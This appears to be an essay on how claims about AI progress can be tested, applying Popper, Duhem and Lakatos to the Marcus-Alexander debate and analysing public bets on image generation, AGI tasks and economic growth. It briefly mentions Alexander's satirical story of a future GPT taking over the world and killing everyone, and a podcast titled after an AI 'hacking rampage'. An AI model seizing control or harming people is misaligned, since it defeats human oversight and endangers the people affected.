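Popper admired the 1919 test of Einstein's theory of gravity, in which Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun bends starlight. Einstein's and Newton's theories predicted different amounts, so at least one of them had to be wrong. Popper thought Freud's theory was never at risk of being proved wrong in this way. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another jumps in to save it. A Freudian can explain the first man's act by a repressed desire and the second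 man's by the same desire put to better use. Popper thought untestable theories could still be meaningful, and he allowed that people might later find a way to test them.

By this standard, skeptics take the bigger risk of being proved wrong. A single language model that does X would refute the claim "Language models will never do X". No number of failed models can refute "A bigger model will eventually do X", because the next one might succeed. A proponent can take an equal risk by specifying a date or a model size.

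### Why one result rarely refutes a theory

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that nobody tests a theory by itself. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, so when it fails, the theory or any of those assumptions could be wrong. Duhem wrote that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed," in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

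When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it had to be and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so they supposed another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and in that case Newton's theory was wrong.

When Marcus predicts that a model will fail a question, he relies on his claim that the model has no internal picture of the world, but he also assumes that the answer isn't in the training data and that no shortcut leads to it. If the model passes, he can give up one of those assumptions and keep the claim. A proponent whose prediction fails can similarly blame the prompt or a broken test, and such explanations are sometimes correct on either side.

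Popper accepted a rescue like this if it led to new predictions that could fail, as the supposed planet did. He called it ad hoc if it only protected the theory. "The model memorized that question" is a legitimate reply from a skeptic who then predicts that the model will fail new, private questions of the same kind. If the model passes those too, and the skeptic answers that something similar must have been in the training data, the reply has become ad hoc. A proponent who blames the prompt should likewise expect the model to pass with a reworded prompt.

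### Lakatos on research programmes

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who taught alongside Popper, thought that Popper's rule would rule out too much good science. If the Earth goes around the sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly during the year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), nobody detected this shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, and astronomers were right to accept the theory before then.

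Lakatos judged a whole series of related theories, which he called a research programme. Its hard core is the set of claims its supporters refuse to give up. For many proponents of AI, this is the belief that general intelligence will come from training large neural networks on enough data. A protective belt of other assumptions surrounds the hard core, and supporters can change these when a prediction fails. Marcus's protective belt included the assumption that a later model's training data did not contain the questions earlier put to GPT-3. He gave up that assumption when the model answered them.

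A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it appeared on schedule in 1758. A programme is degenerating if its revisions only explain away what has already gone wrong, or if its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers explained after the fact each revolution that happened in a country where the theory had not predicted one.

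A prediction supports a research program only if rival programs don't make the same prediction. Marcus offered to bet that he would find failures in GPT-4, but Alexander also expected him to find them, so the result could not have favored either side.

Skeptics can use Lakatos's terms against the claim that AGI has arrived. People once took AGI to mean human-level ability in every area. Chen and his co-authors define it without requiring a body, goals of one's own or quick learning, which current systems lack or are poor at. If proponents drop a requirement whenever systems fail to meet it, and the new definition predicts nothing about the next system, they are explaining away failures. But a definition isn't a prediction, and engineers can keep producing surprising results while people disagree about what to call them.

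Skeptics have a mixed record too. In May 2025, they could have cited the very low scores on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence for their prediction that language models can't solve unfamiliar puzzles, but 14 months later the best model was solving most of the benchmark's puzzles. A skeptic who now says the puzzles never tested anything important has made a degenerating move, unless the new view also predicts where the next models will fail.

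Lakatos held that a degenerating research programme could recover, and he set no deadline for recovery. Calling a programme degenerating therefore describes its recent record but doesn't refute it.

### What skeptics have put at risk

Marcus named in advance a result that would prove him wrong. In June 2022, Scott Aaronson asked for tasks that GPT-10 would do badly if nobody added any new ideas. Marcus said he would post a YouTube video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just like GPT-3 but bigger could read whole novels, watch whole movies, answer subtle questions about the characters' conflicts and motives, and "tell us when to laugh".

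The problem is that GPT-10 must differ from GPT-3 only in size. Developers have since trained models to follow instructions and to reason before answering, so Marcus wouldn't owe anyone a video even if one of these models understood movies perfectly. Taken literally, the condition is impossible to meet, because GPT-3 accepted only text and a larger copy of it couldn't watch a movie. His promise tests the pure form of the scaling hypothesis, but companies have little reason to build the model that would settle it.

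Marcus and four other researchers also made a much narrower claim in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure are Not Represented by o3* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025). The claim covers one ability in one OpenAI model. They treat that ability, expertise in the nested structure of sentences, as a core component of AGI. People can test whether o3 handles such sentences correctly. It is harder to test whether o3 represents the principles behind them, since a model might get the sentences right by a shortcut. A result from either test would be weak evidence about o3's successors.

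Other skeptical forecasts are hard to test unless AGI arrives. *A Bear Case*, an essay from early 2025, predicts that progress will continue but that no currently known way of improving AI will be enough for AGI. It gives no dates, so nearly any new model short of AGI would fit the prediction. Reaching AGI by known methods would refute the essay, but by then the forecast would no longer be useful.

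Someone who says only "It doesn't really understand" hasn't named a result that would prove the claim wrong. Alexander made fun of this in 2022 with a story in which a future GPT takes over the world and kills everyone. Alien archaeologists later find Caesar and Alexander the Great in its training data and conclude that it was only matching patterns and never showed true intelligence. The aliens might be right if by intelligence they mean a particular inner process. A skeptic who has such a process in mind can make the claim testable by describing what researchers should find inside the network. Researchers have already found a representation of the board inside the model trained on Othello moves.

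Marcus's more recent writing contains both kinds of claim. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code "genuinely impressive" but "obviously not AGI". He points out that it makes plenty of mistakes, but doesn't say what error rate would be low enough. He also calls neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, a starting point and not a panacea. This caution is sensible, but it means a failed hybrid system won't count against him, just as one failed language model doesn't count against the scaling hypothesis.

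Pinker raised a different difficulty in 2022. He doubted that bigger GPTs would stop making the mistakes that Marcus and Davis had found, and he added that even if they did, this would not show that GPT was approaching AGI. It certainly wouldn't prove it. But if a failure is evidence against an approach, a success has to be evidence for it. Let H be the claim that the current approach leads to AGI. The rules of probability require that

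P(H) = P(fail) × P(H given fail) + P(pass) × P(H given pass)

Suppose someone gives H a 40% chance and thinks the next model has a 70% chance of failing some test. If a failure would lower their confidence in H to 30%, a pass has to raise it to about 63%. Someone who would lower their confidence after a failure but leave it unchanged after a pass is inconsistent.

Pinker can partly avoid this problem because he thinks "general intelligence" is meaningless. If he is right, no test result bears on H. He cares more about whether people produce language the way GPT-3 does, and his evidence on that question holds even if the model's answers improve. GPT-3 learned from half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years.

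### What proponents have put at risk

"Scaling will fix it" is as hard to disprove as "it doesn't really understand" unless its proponents give a date or a model size. Some proponents have tied the claim to measurements. Researchers plot how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as they add parameters, data and computation, and for years the plots followed smooth curves. In *scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern answers a list of complaints about large models by saying that "the curves have not bent". If they flattened, that would be evidence against this version of the hypothesis.

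A curve that hasn't bent yet is weak evidence about where it will end. Many things grow along an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off at a limit. At a tenth of its limit, an S-curve is hard to tell from exponential growth. An exponential curve matched to its beginning would be only about 11% too high at that point, but twice as high as the S-curve when the S-curve reached half its limit. Smaller errors in predicting text also don't show which abilities a model will gain.

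Chen and his co-authors' first two tiers of evidence for "AGI is already here" list things that the best models had already done, so those results could not have counted against the claim. The claim still seems easier to test than the opposing one, because the systems already exist. To test it, they could name a long list of human tasks, draw some at random that nobody had tried on the models, and give the success rate below which they would withdraw the claim. That rate would have to be fairly high, because their definition requires "almost all" tasks.

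### Whether scaling won

The improvement since 2022 is the hardest case to interpret. Language models used to give muddled answers to a question about a dead cow, and they have since settled open problems in mathematics. In that time developers made the models larger, but they also trained them to reason at length and gave them tools such as web search and the ability to run programs. Proponents can therefore say that scaling worked, while Marcus can say that the field needed new ideas, as he had predicted.

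Marcus had tried to prevent this sort of argument in 2022, when Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, a language researcher at Edinburgh, asked the field for falsifiable predictions. Marcus asked him to define his terms, and Miceli-Barone wrote a short description of the current approach. Marcus then proposed to count anything outside that description as a paradigm shift. He gave the example of a system that uses a language model as one component of a larger design, alongside a memory that can store and retrieve exact statements.

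Alexander had drawn the line elsewhere. He gave a 40% chance that AGI would need no further paradigm shift "beyond the bare minimum" for handling more than short text. He counted sensors, actuators and larger attention windows (which let a model take in more text at once) as part of that minimum. The two rules classify the changes since GPT-3 differently.

| Change since GPT-3 | Marcus's rule | Alexander's rule |
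|---|---|---|
| More parameters, data and computation | No shift | No shift |
| Longer inputs, images and video | Unclear | No shift |
| Training to reason before answering | Probably a shift, since it isn't simply scaling | Probably no shift |
| Running programs and searching the web | Close to his own example of a shift | Unclear, since a tool might count as an actuator |

Alexander's rule is very lenient. He would still say there had been no paradigm shift if AGI differed from the AI of 2022 about as much as that AI differed from the AI of 2015. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind every GPT, in 2017, so under his rule another invention as important might not count as a paradigm shift.

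Marcus's rule may be too strict. If every change other than size counts as a paradigm shift, he was almost certain to be right, because engineers rarely leave a design unchanged for years. In one of his own estimates, he used a narrower rule, giving less than a 20% chance of reaching AGI with scaling and the known network types, including transformers, "alone". Today's reasoning models are still transformers, so whether they count as a shift depends on whether "alone" also excludes new training methods.

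Marcus also anticipated that both sides might claim the same system as a victory. He imagined a first AGI that was half language model and half Cyc, a huge hand-built collection of facts and rules. Its builders might declare victory for language models, he wrote, and he would be entitled to a moral victory for symbols. He claimed a similar victory in July 2025 in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*.

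Some of the evidence supports him. Scientific American reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% by itself on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions, and 38.6% with tools. But the tools that added those 13 points included web search as well as running programs, and looking up a fact supports the case for symbolic reasoning much less than running a program does. A version that used several copies of the model reached 44.4%, and that further gain of about six points may have come more from extra computation than from symbols.

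To find out how much of the progress came from size, someone would have to train four models: a small one and a large one, each with and without training to reason. If the large model did well without that training, scaling would explain the progress, and if the small one did well with it, the new idea would. If only the large model with the training did well, both sides would be partly right. Apple's researchers made part of this comparison with their puzzles. The same Claude model did better on medium-sized puzzles with its reasoning switched on, so model size wasn't the only thing that mattered.

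The evidence so far favors Marcus on whether size alone would be enough, and Alexander on how much neural networks could learn to do. It doesn't settle their forecasts about AGI, because neither man thinks AGI has arrived. Marcus put the chance that AGI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and Alexander put it at 60%. AGI that came from such a shift would therefore favor Marcus's forecast by only 1.5 to 1, while AGI without one would favor Alexander's by 4 to 1.

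### If AGI does need a new paradigm

Alexander later argued that proponents could lose this dispute and still be right about the timing. His May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T years more. On the version that fits his numbers, the chance that the wait for the next advance ends within t years is

t / (T + t)

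The transformer was nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as deep learning within about five years. He expects advances to come sooner than this because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that needing a new paradigm means AGI is surely far off, but it gives little reason to be confident that AGI is near. The same formula leaves a one-in-four chance that nothing as important as the transformer arrives for another 27 years. The formula also counts any advance of that size, while AGI might need a particular one, or several.

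The answer depends heavily on how fundamental the missing piece is. Alexander's list starts with the neural networks of the 1950s. If AGI needed something as basic as that, the 25% point would be more than 20 years away. He thinks this is unlikely, because the human brain is a neural network and has general intelligence. Marcus's position doesn't require such a fundamental change either, because he wants to add to deep learning rather than replace it.

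Alexander also expects companies to look for a new paradigm only when scaling stops working. He predicts "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have, after which scaling will continue from where it left off. This could make his view very hard to refute, because progress by either route would fit it. But he gave a length of time, so he would be wrong if scaling stalled and companies spent five years looking for a replacement.

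### Disagreements that evidence may not settle

Alexander's argument resembles one that the inventor Ray Kurzweil has made for decades. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off along an S-curve, but he thinks a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis disagrees with him and thinks the whole process levels off too. Fisher and Severini use their dispute to argue that such disagreements are largely philosophical.

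They ran no survey or experiment. They traced the debate from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1983 prediction of a technological "singularity" to recent books and economics papers, and asked what each camp had to assume. They found three questions on which everyone needs an answer and nobody has a scientific proof:

- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we could recognize it
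- how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology
- whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall

Fisher and Severini are persuasive about the people in their study, who were arguing over whether AGI will transform society. Vinge and Modis disagreed about history on the largest scale, and no benchmark score could have settled that disagreement. But Fisher and Severini's conclusion doesn't apply to disputes over whether a particular model can solve a particular kind of problem.

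Even some of the larger questions lead to predictions that can be proved wrong. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini report that internet use is now about 92% in the United States and still rising. Modis had called the number notional, so he could keep his general view, but the error is a reason to trust his curve less.

### Testing the three claims

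Claim (a), that a system can't do X today, is the easiest to test. The two sides need to agree on the model, the settings, the kind of problem and the success rate that would count as doing X, then try the model on new questions. The result applies only to that version of the system.

Claim (b), that this way of building AI will never do X, can be refuted but never proved. One system built this way that reliably does X would refute it, while repeated failures only make it more likely. Before anyone can test the claim, the skeptic has to say whether additions, most obviously reasoning training and tools, would still count as the same approach. A proponent who says that the approach will succeed has to give a date, because without one no failure can count against the prediction.

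Claim (c), that a system isn't AGI, becomes testable once people agree on a definition with a passing score. They can't settle the definition by experiment, though one that excluded most people or included pocket calculators would plainly be bad. If Marcus and Chen accept a model's scores but still disagree about the model, more tests won't help until one of them says which score would change his mind.

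## Bets and tests fixed in advance

Betting is one way to make people commit to a score. Before anyone knows the result, the two sides have to agree on what will count as success, when to check, and who settles disputes. The odds also give some indication of how confident each side is. Someone who risks $1 to win $4 will lose money on average unless they win at least 20% of the time, so they presumably think their chances are at least that good.

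But people can agree on terms that don't measure what they were arguing about. Alexander's 2022 bet with his reader Vitor is a well-documented example. People argued about the grading for three years, and then about what the result meant.

### Five pictures by June 2025

The bet was about compositionality, which here means combining the parts of a scene correctly. When Alexander asked DALL-E 2 for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew most of the right shapes and colors but arranged them incorrectly. He expected slightly better models to fix this. Vitor thought a fix required an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", or as hard as building a general intelligence.

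In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, the two would take the best image generator of the day, with Alexander choosing which one, and ask it for these pictures:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
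- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

The model would get ten tries at each prompt. A prompt would pass if at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail, and Alexander would win if three of the five prompts passed. The loser would pay $100, and Gwern would settle any disagreement. The two bettors also let robots stand in for people, because some models would not generate pictures of humans.

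Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had passed none of the prompts, and Google's PARTI had passed two. PARTI got a third one right on its 11th picture, one too late to count. Another Google model, Imagen, passed three by his count: the cat, the llama and the basketball. He admitted he was being generous about the basketball picture, where the robot's little hat was the main sign that it was a farmer.

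His readers objected, so Surge AI, Edwin Chen's company, asked ten of the people it employs to evaluate AI output to judge each picture. Nine accepted one of the cats. They split five to five on the best llama, partly because its bell looked like a globe, and none of them thought the robot was a farmer. Surge also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. None of the guesses it published mentioned lipstick, a farmer or a cathedral. This test is harsh, since people often leave out things they can see, but it keeps them from seeing a farmer only because they expect one.

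Alexander had also been stricter with DALL-E 2, failing it on the same prompt because its farmer stood in front of the cathedral. When Surge had 20 people compare the two models' robot farmers, they slightly preferred DALL-E 2's. Surge concluded that the bet should continue. Alexander accepted a score of one out of five and agreed to wait.

Chen's team tried again in January 2024 with DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. DALL-E 3 did better, passing on the cat and the farmer, but the llama still had no bell on its tail and the raven had no key. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had asked forecasters whether a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. The 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but the question resolved as No. Alexander reports prediction-market odds of 62%, which may come from another site or day. Forecasters had to predict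 both how good the models would get and how strict Chen would be. A single miss at 90% doesn't prove they were badly calibrated, because one in ten such forecasts should fail.

Alexander judged that a newer version of Imagen had passed three prompts by December 2024, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm it. On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT's 4o model, which got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, after deciding that the basketball was red enough given the picture's yellow tint.

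### What winning the bet showed

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet, but wrote that he had stayed out of it in 2022 because it was "a stupid bet". He objected that the prompts had been public for three years, that models can memorize, and that a company can make extra training pictures to fix any known problem. He tried his own prompts and found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. One prompt asked for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. 4o failed it four times in a row. In the first picture, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

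Marcus accused Alexander of proving a mild claim about five prompts and then declaring victory on a much larger one. Alexander had given grounds for this charge by opening his post with the statement that he had bet on AI "master[ing]" compositionality. But he ended the same post with a failure he had found. He asked 4o for a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper, with a basketball under its arm and a key-carrying raven on its shoulder, and it couldn't get everything right. He guessed that the model loses track of a long prompt much as a person would after hearing it once. He admitted that he couldn't prove this, and that the model, unlike the person, still has access to the whole prompt.

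Both failures involve prompts with more details than most of the original five. Suppose a model gets each of five unusual details right 80% of the time, independently. It will draw the whole scene correctly only 33% of the time, and four attempts in a row will all fail about 20% of the time. So Marcus's four failures show that 4o was unreliable on such scenes, but not that it couldn't combine parts at all. He agreed that 4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, and reported that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

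Marcus could have made the stronger objection that the terms let a model win while getting most of its pictures wrong, even if it had memorized nothing. If each picture has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. At that rate, the model passes three or more of the five prompts about 99% of the time.

| Chance that one picture is right | Chance that a prompt passes in ten tries | Chance of winning the bet | Chance of winning with one try per prompt |
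|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

A model that draws the scene correctly once in 15 tries therefore has an even chance of winning. We wouldn't say that an illustrator who got 14 out of 15 commissions wrong had mastered the work. Alexander's right to choose the model also made the bet easier to win. If he had tried four unrelated models that were each right 5% of the time, there would have been about a 79% chance that at least one met the terms.

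The calculation assumes that every prompt is equally hard and that the ten tries are independent. Real models can break both assumptions. A model that always gets the cat and the farmer right and never gets the other three is right 40% of the time but can never win. DALL-E 3's result looked something like this.

Despite the generous terms, the winning model, 4o, was almost certainly right much more than 20% of the time on these prompts, since a model with that success rate would get all five right on the first try only once in 3,125 attempts. But five successes don't show that it was nearly perfect, because a model that is right 55% of the time would get all five about 5% of the time. Alexander later agreed with the judges' decision to reject the earlier models, which he said had got some pictures right by coincidence.

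The result refutes the prediction that AI would still fail these prompts in 2025. It doesn't show whether 4o has the internal model of the world that Vitor thought necessary, because he and Alexander never agreed that a win for Alexander would count as evidence of one.

Marcus ended his reply by offering Alexander a new bet that failures like these would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The two would first need to define "easy". They could use the average number of new prompts a critic needs to find a failure, which would be five for a model that fails 20% of the critic's prompts and a hundred for one that fails 1%.

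### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

Marcus made a much larger offer in May 2022, after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that AI would not be able to do at least three of these five things in 2029:

- watch a movie and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
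- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Other people added money, and within days Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that the pool had reached half a million dollars. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, offered to host the bet. Musk never accepted the bet.

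The offer is better than the image bet in some ways, because it covers several quite different abilities and nobody can memorize answers about a movie that hasn't come out yet. But Marcus didn't put a number on "reliably" or say who would choose the movies or grade the answers. In June 2024, two years after proposing the test, he added that a single system had to do all three. That suits a test of general intelligence, but it also made the test harder. If Musk had already accepted, he could fairly have refused the change.

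In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him a $1 million bet against this. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. The bet would have been a poor test of AGI by most definitions. Marcus explained in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that his side only had to find one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. He added that he wouldn't have taken Musk's side either.

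Musk didn't respond. On August 31, 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that this is much the same as his earlier forecast, with the deadline two years later. Marcus offered Musk another million-dollar bet and again got no answer.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. On December 30, 2024, he and Marcus published ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They kept four of the five tests that Marcus had offered Musk and left out the cooking test, because neither wanted the result to depend on robots.

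They expected ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks: following a new movie, following a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two more require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases and writing the 10,000 lines of code. The last four are at the limit of what people can do: producing Pulitzer-caliber books, producing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and formalizing proofs. Even if AI does all six of the easier tasks, Brundage needs two of these four to win.

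If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage should be at least 91% sure of winning. But both promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charities. People may accept worse odds on those terms than if they could keep the money.

The terms deal with several problems that the image bet left open. A panel of judges accepted by both men will decide, and it can take months and consult anyone. The budget for adapting a system to a task is about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work, which rules out a machine built at enormous expense for one job. The judges can also count a task that nobody has tried as passed if they think AI could have done it within that budget. This is fair to Brundage, because companies may never bother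 to build an obituary writer, but it means the judges have to imagine a test instead of running one.

To pass the proof test, a system has to correctly translate all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. A system with a 95% chance of getting each paper right would pass only 36% of the time, and it would need a 96.6% chance on each paper to have an even chance of passing. The image bet gave an even chance to a model that was right 6.7% of the time. The proof test therefore requires a success rate more than 14 times as high, though both sound like reasonable ways to find out if an AI can do something.

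In early January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Metaculus forecasters also gave AI a 96% chance of doing at least three of Marcus's five original tasks before 2030. The two forecasts are compatible because Brundage's deadline is two years earlier and he needs AI to succeed at some of the hardest things people do.

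By September 2, 2026, Marcus thought AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. A few weeks earlier, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, had promoted an episode in which he and his producer would "demolish" Marcus's 2022 predictions. *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (Shapira, 2026) lists the letter to Musk, which contains four of the same tasks. The judges haven't ruled on any task, so for now each side is judging the results itself.

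The judges might have trouble with the video-game task. The day after Marcus gave his count, ARC Prize reported GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Brundage could argue that Astra had learned new games and solved original puzzles in them. Marcus could answer that "almost any new video game" includes long commercial games, which are very different from small puzzles on a grid. The judges could settle this by testing the AI on, say, ten games released in late 2027, alongside people who have never played them.

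### Alexander's five predictions

A person can also commit to a prediction without finding anyone to bet against. In 2022, Alexander gave probabilities for five claims about deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Only two have a deadline of 2030, and the other three depend on when AGI arrives.

| Prediction | Probability | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning will be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Almost certainly true |
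| Before 2030, such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old | 66% | Open |
| AGI will be an important descendant of the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open until AGI arrives |
| The same, with no paradigm shift centered on deliberately added neurosymbolic systems | 66% | Open until AGI arrives |
| The same, with no further paradigm shift beyond a bare minimum | 40% | Open until AGI arrives |

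The first was a safe prediction, and Marcus has since granted that Astra made important advances. The second is more interesting but sets two standards. A ten-year-old makes plenty of embarrassing errors, so a model could do better than one and still make many. Several models did better than adults on the car-wash question, but that was only one question. To score the prediction, someone would have to give new practical questions to a model and a group of ten-year-olds, and decide how many errors count as "few".

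The Brier score, a common way to grade probabilities, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. If the second prediction comes true, Alexander scores (0.66 − 1)², or about 0.12. If it fails, he scores about 0.44. Someone who answered 50% to everything would always score 0.25.

A large set of dated forecasts is a more useful test than one or two predictions, whose score is mostly luck. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect anything they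 promised in six months to take six to 18 months. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result favors his position, though he says his own forecasts were also too slow. Fast progress doesn't settle whether the current approach will reach AGI, but it is evidence against skeptics who expected progress to stall in that period.

### Bets on the economy

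Some people avoid arguing about definitions by betting on official statistics. In February 2026, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer offered to bet that the economy would stay basically normal through February 2029. He chose measures such as unemployment and GDP because fuzzy terms like AGI, he wrote, "let people move the goalposts endlessly" (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*).

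*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a similar wager that five people agreed on in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if real GDP per person in the United States grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. They measure growth from the previous peak, so an ordinary recovery from a deep recession doesn't count.

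The bet will have a clear winner and is a good test of claims about AI's effect on GDP, but the result will be harder to interpret as evidence about AI itself. Laws, a shortage of electricity or slow-moving companies could keep growth below 15% even if AI could do every office job. A skeptic who wins may therefore have been right about the economy but wrong about AI's intelligence.

### How to write a better test

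Different terms could have prevented most of the later arguments over these bets. A better image bet might require a model to draw 100 new scenes, one picture each, and get at least 90 right. A model that gets 95% of such scenes right would pass about 99% of the time, while one that gets 80% right would pass less than 1% of the time. A different pass mark would make the test easier or harder, but both sides would still know what success rate they were arguing about.

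Each side could write half of the scenes after the company has finished training the model, and keep them private until the test. This would address Marcus's worry about public prompts, and scoring the two halves separately would show if one side's scenes were much harder. The writers should also agree on what each prompt means, because some of Surge's raters couldn't tell whether the man or the cat was supposed to wear the top hat.

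Human artists should get the same prompts. Alexander assumes that a smart person can complete any prompt, however complicated, but he didn't test this, and a tired illustrator might also forget the bell. A pass mark of 90 scenes is close to human level if artists get 93 right, but well above it if they get 70. Marcus and Brundage's coding task needs the same human comparison, since few programmers could write 10,000 lines without a bug.

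The judges should grade the pictures without knowing which ones a machine made. They could practice on old pictures first, to see how often they disagree about things like red basketballs. Alexander and Vitor had named Gwern as the judge, but Alexander announced an early victory himself, and Chen had Surge's raters grade the pictures after readers objected. It would have been simpler to agree that nobody could claim a win until Gwern had seen the pictures.

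Before the test, both sides should also write down which wider belief a pass or a fail would change, and by how much. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they didn't say what success at seven would show. Brundage would lose the bet if an AI did all six of the easier tasks and formalized every proof, but produced no great books, screenplays or Nobel-caliber science. He could still reasonably believe that the AI was generally intelligent, because most people can't produce those either.
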